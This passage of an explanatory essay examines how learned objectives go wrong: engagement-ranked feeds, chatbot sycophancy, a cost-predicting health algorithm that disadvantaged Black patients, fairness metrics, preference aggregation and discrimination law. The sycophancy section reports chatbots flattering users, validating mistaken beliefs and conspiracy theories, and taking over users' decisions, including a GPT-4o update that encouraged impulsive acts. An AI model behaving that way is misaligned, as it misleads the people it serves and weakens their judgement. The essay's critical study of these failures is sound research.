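The platform can measure the items viewed but not their value. When $p$ rises from 0 to 0.75, her visits become two and a half times as long and lose three-quarters of their value. A platform that takes longer visits as a sign of happier users will keep raising $p$ until it reaches 0.8, when the app is worth nothing to her. Above 0.8, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts.

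Longer visits can also be a good sign. If $p$ stays at zero and $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, she again views five items, but the visit is now worth 10. The platform would record the same average visit length in both cases.

Some moreishness may be good for her, because content that hooks people is often more enjoyable. If the value of an item were $3 + 2p$, she would do best with $p$ at 0.5, where a visit is worth 5. A platform that maximised viewing would still raise $p$ to about 0.88, where a visit would be worth nothing to her. Platforms can also waste people's time without hooking them, for instance by offering a long series of instructional videos when a short one would do.

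Kleinberg and colleagues suggest telling these cases apart by asking users how they feel after a visit and checking whether they report feeling better after longer visits. A platform could also measure both how many people open the app and how long they stay. If a change lengthens visits but leads fewer people to open the app, the content has probably become harder to stop using without becoming more valuable.

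The model fits an evening lost to videos better than it fits Tony's betting. Its user correctly predicts what a visit will be worth on average, and she stays away if it would leave her worse off. Moreish content can therefore cancel out all the benefit she gets from the app, but on average it can't leave her worse off than if the app did not exist. Tony might be worse off because he misjudges how his evenings will go, or because each bet makes the next one harder to resist. Kleinberg and colleagues note that formal models of addiction include this second effect but theirs does not. Or a notification might draw him in before system 2 is involved, much as the model's user can come across a platform's videos inside other apps.

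### Changing what people see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what people saw on Twitter (now X) with what they said they wanted to see. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

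Participants rated the engagement ranking's tweets very slightly higher overall than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Its tweets were also angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, and participants felt worse about those opponents after reading them. They reported feeling angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier.

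Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. For political tweets, the results therefore look like the two-system model, in which people use a platform more but get less of what they say they want. But Twitter measured time on the whole platform, so something other than political tweets may have kept people there.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of about twenty. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement feed, and they made readers happier. The drawback was that the simulated feed achieved this mainly by removing tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. In Agan and colleagues' Facebook audits,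 by contrast, users' stated preferences did not favour their own race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side more deliberately.

The researchers avoided this drawback by ranking tweets that didn't attack the other side above equally wanted tweets that did. This feed had much less of this hostility, without including more tweets from people's own side. But the researchers, not the users, chose the tie-break, so it works as a mild normative constraint. Nobody used either simulated feed, and about half of the available tweets came from the engagement ranking, so a platform choosing from millions of tweets might get different results. Participants' quick verdicts on the tweets may also differ from their reflective preferences.

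A much larger experiment changed the feeds that people actually used. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report results for 9,386 people who installed a browser extension that could alter what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment lasted six months, around the American presidential election of 2024. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives:

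- The first moved constructive posts and comments up.
- The second did the same and also moved toxic ones down.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- The fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both parties to value.
- The fifth added news from reliable sources.

Taken together, the alternative rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. A platform can therefore change its ranking this way without necessarily reducing the time people spend on it.

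But the changes had no detectable effect on well-being, which the researchers measured by asking people how often they had felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and how often their days had been interesting. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. The ranking that moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without significantly worsening people's experiences.

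These results suggest that even experts can't easily improve on engagement-based feeds. Specialists had chosen the alternatives carefully, yet after months of use people felt no better and liked their feeds a little less. People spent more time on X with the new feeds, but that doesn't show they preferred them, since longer visits can mean that people get more value from a feed or that they find it harder to stop scrolling.

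However, the experiment is only indirect evidence about correcting people's choices for their own sake. Stray and colleagues designed the rankings to improve relations between political groups, not to show people what they would want on reflection. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while people mostly use social media on their phones, and only 3,739 people completed the final survey, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement in well-being. A feed built around users' considered wishes might do better.

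### When users approve of flattery

Chatbot developers rely more on ratings and comparisons than on viewing time. Ratings should be safer to learn from than swipes, because users have to judge an answer to rate it. But people can sincerely approve of an answer that is bad for them, and a chatbot trained on their approval will give them more answers like it.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also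 said user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

Users' approval then misled OpenAI a second time. The company tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, then began to withdraw it three days later. This is the clearest known case of a company training on people's immediate approval and getting a product it did not want. But the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data, so the thumbs ratings may not have been the main cause of the problem.

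Other chatbots flattered people too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from seven developers and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. Some of the models, including GPT-4o, are now old, so current chatbots may do better or worse.

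Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on the effects of flattery, with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot that either supported or criticised their actions. All participants rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

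| | Imagined disputes, first experiment | Imagined disputes, second experiment | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief that they were right** | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| **Willingness to repair the relationship** | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The table shows the effect of flattering replies relative to critical ones. Flattery also affected the letters that some participants wrote to the other person: 50% apologised or admitted fault after flattering replies, compared with 75% after critical ones. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, and those who received them were more willing to consult the same source again. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence on them.

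The experiments show that the advice people approve of is not always good, but they probably overstate the damage flattery does. They had no neutral condition (the researchers had found that readers often took neutral replies as support), so part of the difference may come from critical replies making people more apologetic. In the real conflicts, the chatbot heard only one side, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also measured what people intended to do after a single exchange, not whether they lost any friends.

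In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for conversations with the potential to disempower the user, in which the AI might distort what the user believes, make moral judgements for the user, or take over decisions and actions that depend on the user's values, such as writing every message to a romantic partner.

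Severe cases were rare. About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and each of the other two kinds was less common but still above one in 10,000. The most common way of distorting beliefs was to flatter the user by confirming what they already thought. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% to have acted against their own values. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following an AI's advice may never tell it.

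The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, of all three kinds, received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted on the AI's advice or adopted its moral judgements in ways that did not fit their own values. But it was still above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't realised it was false.

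The researchers compared different conversations and did not follow the same people over time, so the data don't quite show that people liked the advice at first and changed their minds after trying it. They also identified many of the harmful cases by looking for expressions of regret, so we would expect users to have rated those conversations badly. The high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations don't have this problem, and they are a good reason not to train a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone.

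Developers usually train on a reward model's scores rather than directly on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and let the reward model pick the best. Giving it more answers to choose from barely changed the share of disempowering picks. It therefore favoured such answers less than users' ratings would suggest, but it did little to prevent them. The prompts were artificial and the AI that judged the answers was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

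### Why the short-term choice may be the right one

The two-system model gives no weight to system 1's pleasure, so once system 2 has had enough, the user gets nothing from another video, even if it makes her laugh. If we count that pleasure, and each unplanned video gives her 0.5 units of it, the result changes. When $p$ is 0.75 she watches three of these videos, so her visit is worth 2.5 instead of 1, which is still less than the 4 she would get with no moreishness. If each video gives her 1.2 units, which is more than she would gain by doing something else, the visit is worth 4.6 and the moreish feed is better for her.

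Her behaviour is the same in each case, so a critic who says the feed harms her must explain why her enjoyment counts for so little. This is fairly easy in Tony's case, because he loses money and says he wants to stop, but harder in the case of someone who meant to watch two funny videos and watched five. Comfort matters too, since a person who has just quarrelled with a friend may need sympathy that evening more than a fair assessment of who was to blame. The main outcomes that Cheng and colleagues measured don't include how comforted people felt.

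Regret is also an unreliable guide to what was good for someone because it may be about the outcome and not the choice, like Tony's on the nights when he loses. Sharma and colleagues describe Claude users who regretted sending messages that the AI had drafted, many of which led to conflict or rejection. They might have been grateful if the same messages had received warm replies. Some people who ought to feel regret never do, like most of the Claude users who acted on conspiracy theories that the AI had validated.

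Overriding people's choices can take something from them even when the choices are bad, and a designer who does so must answer Sugden's objection that planners have no right to decide what people want. Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that people must discover their own values, and that an AI which substitutes its judgement for theirs risks disempowering them, even when this is well meant. They also point out that deferring is often sensible, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice. The high ratings for conversations in which Claude made people's decisions may partly reflect a settled wish to delegate them.

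These are good arguments against an AI that secretly replaces what people choose with what it thinks they should want, but they are much weaker against changes that give people a better chance to choose. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss reminders to take a break, which they treat as items that rarely hook system 1 and have little value but don't use up the user's interest. In the example with $p$ at 0.75, suppose that one item in five is a break with no moreishness and no value, after which she still wants more if she did before. The average visit then falls from five items to four, and its value doubles from 1 to 2. If the content was not moreish to begin with, the same breaks reduce the value of a visit only from 4 to 3.5. She can decide for herself at each break whether she has had enough, so the platform doesn't have to decide for her.

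Letting people choose their own settings in advance works in a similar way. OpenAI observed in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default can't suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT every week. One person might ask for blunt criticism and another for sympathy first. Like Tony's deposit limit, such a setting still favours what the person wanted when they chose it.

### What long-term data could settle

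Most of this evidence covers a single exchange or a single week. The main exception is the six-month feed experiment, which tested a different kind of correction. Sharma and colleagues also cite two randomised trials of sustained chatbot use that found no discernible long-term benefit to users' well-being. This suggests that users' approval of chatbots is not good evidence that chatbots benefit them, but it doesn't show harm.

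A better study would randomly give some people a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and others one that challenges them more, and follow both groups for a year. Researchers could record what each person thought of the advice at the time, then find out whether the quarrel they had asked about ended and what the other person thought of any apology. If highly rated advice led to more broken friendships, developers would know how much to trust immediate ratings. If it didn't, the worry about flattery would rest mostly on what people say they intend to do.

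A betting company could run a similar trial with customers like Tony who have set themselves a deposit limit. It would stop sending midnight offers to half of them and compare the two groups' losses, debts and sleep after six months. It would also have to check whether the customers without offers gambled elsewhere instead, because then stopping the offers would have achieved little. During the six months, the researchers could ask customers about the offers after both good and bad nights and see which regrets lasted. They should also ask everyone at the start which policy they would choose, because people can get used to a product and come to approve of it, as Nadia came to prefer clerical work.

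If customers without offers lost less money and were glad of the change even on nights when they felt like gambling, the company would have no good argument that the offers served them. If they were no better off and missed the offers, their original behaviour would have been a fair guide to what they wanted. A mixed result would be harder to interpret. Tony might end the trial £2,000 richer but bored, and the trial could measure both effects but not whether the money made up for the boredom.

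## How the choice of learned objective affects fairness

An app can predict Tony's bets accurately and still serve him badly. Similarly, an algorithm can predict its target equally well for two groups and still treat one of them unfairly, if the target means something different for each group. The best-known example comes from American hospitals.

### A health algorithm that predicted costs

Many hospitals give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. This help is expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to decide who needs it most. By industry estimates, these algorithms assess about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

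The study used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3%, and asked the doctors of others in the top 45% to consider them. At the 3% threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

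To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm's developers trained it, without using race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. It did so about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients' care went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients' care $34,059. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the scores understated how ill Black patients were relative to white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the lower spending, including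 poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

Costs have the same weakness as Ruth's clicks. They record what patients and doctors did, which depends on obstacles and prejudices as well as on what patients needed.

The researchers then trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only the target. The table shows the results for the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

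| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total costs** | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| **Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays** | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| **Active chronic illnesses** | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from costs to illnesses nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the algorithm worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so neither algorithm is simply more accurate. A hospital that mainly wants to save money has some reason to predict costs, although avoidable costs would be a better target, because these programmes work by preventing emergencies. If the hospital wants to help the sickest people, it should predict illness, but this assumes that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme, and a count of illnesses may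 miss undiagnosed ones.

### What followed

The researchers took their results to the company that made the algorithm, and it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. At the same risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. The company and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the rest of the method, and the algorithm still didn't use race.

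Within days of the study's publication, New York's regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm, Impact Pro, did not discriminate or to stop using it. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* quotes their letter of 25 October 2019. Optum, the UnitedHealth business that sold the algorithm, called the study's conclusions "misleading". According to Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, the company argued that health systems choose patients using much more than predicted cost.

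Doctors had the final say over many patients, but at this hospital their decisions made little difference to the share of Black patients in the programme. That share was 19.2%, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random from patients with similar scores, and by the paper's test the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

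A fairer objection is that the detailed findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre, a limitation that *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* emphasises. The company's national data make it unlikely that the bias was limited to that centre. Those data are weaker evidence about other companies' algorithms, though predicting costs was standard practice in the industry.

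Some of the same researchers later helped other organisations look for similar problems. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) call the mismatch "label choice bias", where a label is the recorded answer that an algorithm learns to predict. They found it far more common than the other main kind of bias, in which an algorithm has the right target but predicts it badly for one group. It is also harder to notice, because a developer who checks accuracy against the wrong target will see no problem. To detect it, someone has to specify what the algorithm should predict and compare its scores with that.

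Software can help with the comparison. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, tested whether a method called AEquity could help choose among total costs, avoidable costs and chronic illnesses as targets. AEquity identified the least biased of the three from the records of only 1,024 patients, although people had to suggest the targets first.

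### Two definitions of fairness

Two of the most common definitions of a fair algorithm appear in a 2020 article by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Let $D$ be 1 if the algorithm selects a person, let $Y$ be 1 if the person qualifies, and let $a$ and $b$ be two groups.

Demographic parity requires the algorithm to select the same proportion of each group:

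$$P(D=1 \mid a) = P(D=1 \mid b)$$

Equal opportunity requires it to select the same proportion of the qualified people in each group:

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=1, a) = P(D=1 \mid Y=1, b)$$

American employment regulators have used a looser version of demographic parity, known as the 80% rule. Under this rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, so if an employer hires 25% of female applicants, it should hire at least 20% of male applicants.

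Demographic parity ignores whether people qualify, which makes it easy to check but sometimes unreasonable. Kusner and Loftus give the example of arrests for violent crime, where equal rates for men and women would make little sense because men commit more of it. Equal opportunity avoids this problem, but someone has to decide what counts as qualified ($Y$), and a prejudiced record of who qualifies can make an unfair algorithm look fair.

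### Twenty people the clicks miss

Suppose a recruitment site has 100 majority and 100 minority applicants for a set of similar jobs, and 50 in each group are suitable. A manager clicks on all 50 suitable majority applicants but only 30 of the 50 suitable minority ones. She clicks on no unsuitable applicants. The site trains an algorithm on her clicks, and the algorithm predicts them perfectly.

If $Y$ means "the manager clicked", the algorithm satisfies equal opportunity, because it selects 100% of the qualifying people in each group, and it makes no errors. If $Y$ means "suitable", it selects 100% of the suitable majority applicants but 60% of the suitable minority applicants, missing 20 people. More clicks or a better algorithm would not fix this, because the algorithm already does what its designers trained it to do.

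The algorithm also breaks the 80% rule, because it selects 50% of one group and 30% of the other. The site could fix that by requiring 40 selections from each group. It would drop ten suitable majority applicants and add ten minority applicants from the 70 whom the manager didn't click. Only 20 of those 70 are suitable, and the algorithm has no information about which. On average, ten picks will find

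$$10 \times \frac{20}{70} \approx 2.9$$

of them, or about three.

| What the site does | Suitable majority applicants selected | Suitable minority applicants selected | Unsuitable applicants selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicts clicks** | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| **Predicts clicks, with 40 from each group** | 40 | About 33 | About 7 |
| **Predicts suitability, with 40 from each group** | 40 | 40 | 0 |

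The quota equalises the totals, but a suitable majority applicant still has an 80% chance of selection, compared with about 66% for a suitable minority applicant. It also creates a new inequality, because all seven unsuitable people selected come from the minority. This violates equalized odds, a stricter standard that also requires equal rates of mistaken selection (*Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, 2026). An employer who met those seven might conclude that minority applicants were weaker, when the fault was in the data.

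The quota does have one advantage that the table leaves out. If the employer interviews the ten extra people, the site learns that about three were suitable. If the employer also interviews ten majority applicants whom the manager didn't click, the site will learn that none were. This small test would show that her clicks are a worse guide to one group than to the other, which the site could not discover from the clicks alone.

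The site might then find the missing people by learning from the manager's choices among majority applicants, which were correct, and applying the same standard to everyone. This would work only if the CVs contained enough information to judge suitability and the same details meant the same thing in both groups. It would fail if, for example, minority applicants had gained their experience at smaller firms because larger ones had rejected them.

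### Choosing what to predict

A hiring site could train its algorithm on clicks, on managers' careful ratings, or on what happens to people after they are hired. It could also add a constraint to any of these.

| Learned objective | Main sources of bias | Cost | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clicks** | Habit, haste and position on the screen | Almost nothing | Applicants use eye-catching job titles |
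| **Deliberate ratings** | Settled prejudice and tired raters | Managers' time | Managers disguise their motives |
| **Later outcomes** | Discrimination at work, and no data on people rejected | Months or years of waiting | Managers promote their favourites |
| **Constrained objective** | Any bias the constraint doesn't cover | Data on group membership, and legal work | Employers shortlist people they won't hire |

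Deliberate ratings would probably help with Ruth, whose bias fades when she takes her time, but not with Graham. Later outcomes don't depend on what either manager thinks of a CV, but people at the company still decide many of them. Suppose majority and minority employees do equally good work, but the company promotes 40% of majority employees and 25% of minority employees. An algorithm that predicts promotion perfectly will rank minority applicants lower, even though its designers trained it on outcomes rather than managers' opinions of CVs.

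Other industries face the same problem. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that credit-scoring algorithms rely on outcomes tied to income, which reflect unequal pay, and that crime figures partly reflect where police look. Kusner and Loftus describe a lender that satisfies equal opportunity because, among people who would repay, it gives loans to the same proportion of disabled and non-disabled people. But if employers discriminate against disabled people, fewer of them will be able to repay, and equal opportunity does not account for that injustice.

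Outcomes also exist only for people who got the job, so the site can never learn how Nadia would have done. A short work test, marked by assessors who can't see names, would avoid both problems and might measure suitability better than anything in the table. But it would take up applicants' time and suit some jobs much better than others.

The simplest constraint is to hide group membership from the algorithm. This isn't enough, since the health algorithm had no data on race and was biased anyway. Hiding group membership can even make decisions less fair when a person makes the final choice, as Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) argue in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*. For example, Ruth might expect majority applicants to average 70 on a skills test and minority applicants to average 60, when both groups actually average 65. An assistant that ignores ethnicity reports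 an average of 65 for all applicants. That matches her overall expectation, so she keeps the ten-point gap. If the assistant instead reports 65 for each group, and she gives its figures and her own beliefs equal weight, her estimates become 67.5 and 62.5, which halves the gap.

Gillis and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to estimate other people's scores on a maths test. Participants who saw averages for men and women combined generally predicted that men would do better, although women had done better. Those who saw separate averages predicted no significant difference. The results are preliminary, come from a single task, and apply to mistaken beliefs, not to a dislike like Graham's.

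### When averaging overrides a minority

A learned objective can also be unfair when nobody is prejudiced or mistaken. Suppose a company trains an AI assistant to schedule interviews and asks 100 applicants to choose between Saturday and Tuesday. Eighty slightly prefer Saturday because they work during the week. The other 20 keep the Sabbath and can't attend on a Saturday. If the company fits one reward model to all their answers, the Bradley-Terry formula puts Saturday ahead by $\ln(80/20)$, about 1.4 points. An assistant trained to get the highest score will offer Saturday to everyone.

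The model has data on how many people chose each day but not on how much the choice mattered to them. If a Saturday interview benefits each of the 80 people by 1 unit and harms each of the 20 by 5, the total is −20, and Tuesday would be better. But measuring how strongly people feel doesn't always protect the minority. If the harm to each of the 20 is 3 units, the total is +20 in favour of Saturday, and the 20 still lose their chance of a job.

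In this case the company can let each applicant pick a day. That isn't possible when one decision has to apply to everyone, such as how a chatbot answers a question about a religious dispute if its developer wants consistent answers. The developer needs a rule for combining preferences, and different rules can give different results. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options.

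| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | A | B | C |
| **4** | A | C | B |
| **9** | B | C | A |
| **4** | C | A | B |
| **2** | C | B | A |

One rule, the Borda count, gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, C, and transfers those votes to the next choice. A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options in pairs. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the rule ignores the narrowest result, A's victory over B, and B wins.

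A reward model applies one of these rules without anyone having chosen it. If each of the 23 people compared every pair of options once, the Bradley-Terry formula would rank the options by total wins, or Borda scores, which are 25 for C, 24 for B and 20 for A. The developers might never realise that they had used a voting system, or that another reasonable one would have made C the loser.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options, any rule that always turns people's rankings into a consistent group ranking must break at least one of three modest conditions: if everyone prefers A to B, so should the group; the group's ranking of A and B should not depend on what people think of C; and no single person should always get their way. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should give up the second condition and compare the many rules that remain. None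 of those rules alone guarantees a small minority much, so anything the minority must not lose needs separate protection.

### What the law requires

Discrimination law already provides some of that protection by limiting which preferences a business may satisfy. In 1967 Celio Diaz applied to be a flight attendant with Pan Am, which hired only women for the job and argued that its passengers preferred them. In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), a federal appeals court ruled that this preference did not justify the policy, since such prejudices were part of what Congress had meant to overcome. Customers' preferences could matter only if the airline could not otherwise perform its main function of transporting passengers safely.

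Even that narrow exception doesn't cover race. In 2010 another appeals court ruled against a nursing home that had kept Black staff away from a resident who didn't want them. If a recruitment site deliberately ranked applicants by ethnicity, it would therefore be a poor defence to say that Graham and the site's other clients liked the results.

Both cases involved deliberate discrimination. A site that trained on Ruth's clicks might mark minority applicants down because of their schools or postcodes, even if it never used ethnicity. American law deals with this through disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a group without good reason. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine in 1971, and in 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

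In late 2026 the disparate impact doctrine is still part of Title VII, but the federal government has turned against it. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to stop using it (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, 2026). In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). These appear to be the 1978 guidelines that contain the 80% rule. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

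Workers can still sue because the DOJ opinion does not change Title VII or end private claims and claims under state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the opinion does not bind courts. Some states are also asking for more safeguards against bias. Since July 2024, New York has told insurers to test their AI systems for bias and to look for a less biased alternative if a system disproportionately affects one group, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*.

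In October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about selective middle schools in Maryland, where parents say a race-neutral admissions policy deliberately disadvantages Asian American children. Balingit (2026) reports in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* that the question is whether proving intentional discrimination requires a group to show that such a policy harmed it disproportionately. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests the ruling could also affect employment cases.

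The Justice Department would require anyone who brings a disparate-impact claim to identify an alternative that is equally effective for the employer and produces less unequal outcomes. Whether such an alternative exists can depend on the learned objective. In the example of the 200 applicants, an algorithm that predicted suitability would find 100 suitable people, while the one that predicts clicks finds 80. But if the employer measured effectiveness by its manager's clicks, the fairer algorithm would look worse, because it would recommend 20 people she hadn't clicked. To win, an applicant would first have to persuade the court that clicks were the wrong measure.

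The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, addresses the data more directly. It classes AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their developers must examine the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future data, as when a site learns from clicks on its own rankings. They must also take steps to prevent and reduce these biases. Under strict safeguards, developers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity if they need it to detect and correct bias.

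They must also state their assumptions about what their data are meant to measure. A site that trained on clicks would have to explain why a click indicates a suitable applicant, and regulators could challenge the explanation. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for recruitment systems. Unless that delay took effect, a newly launched recruitment system must already comply.
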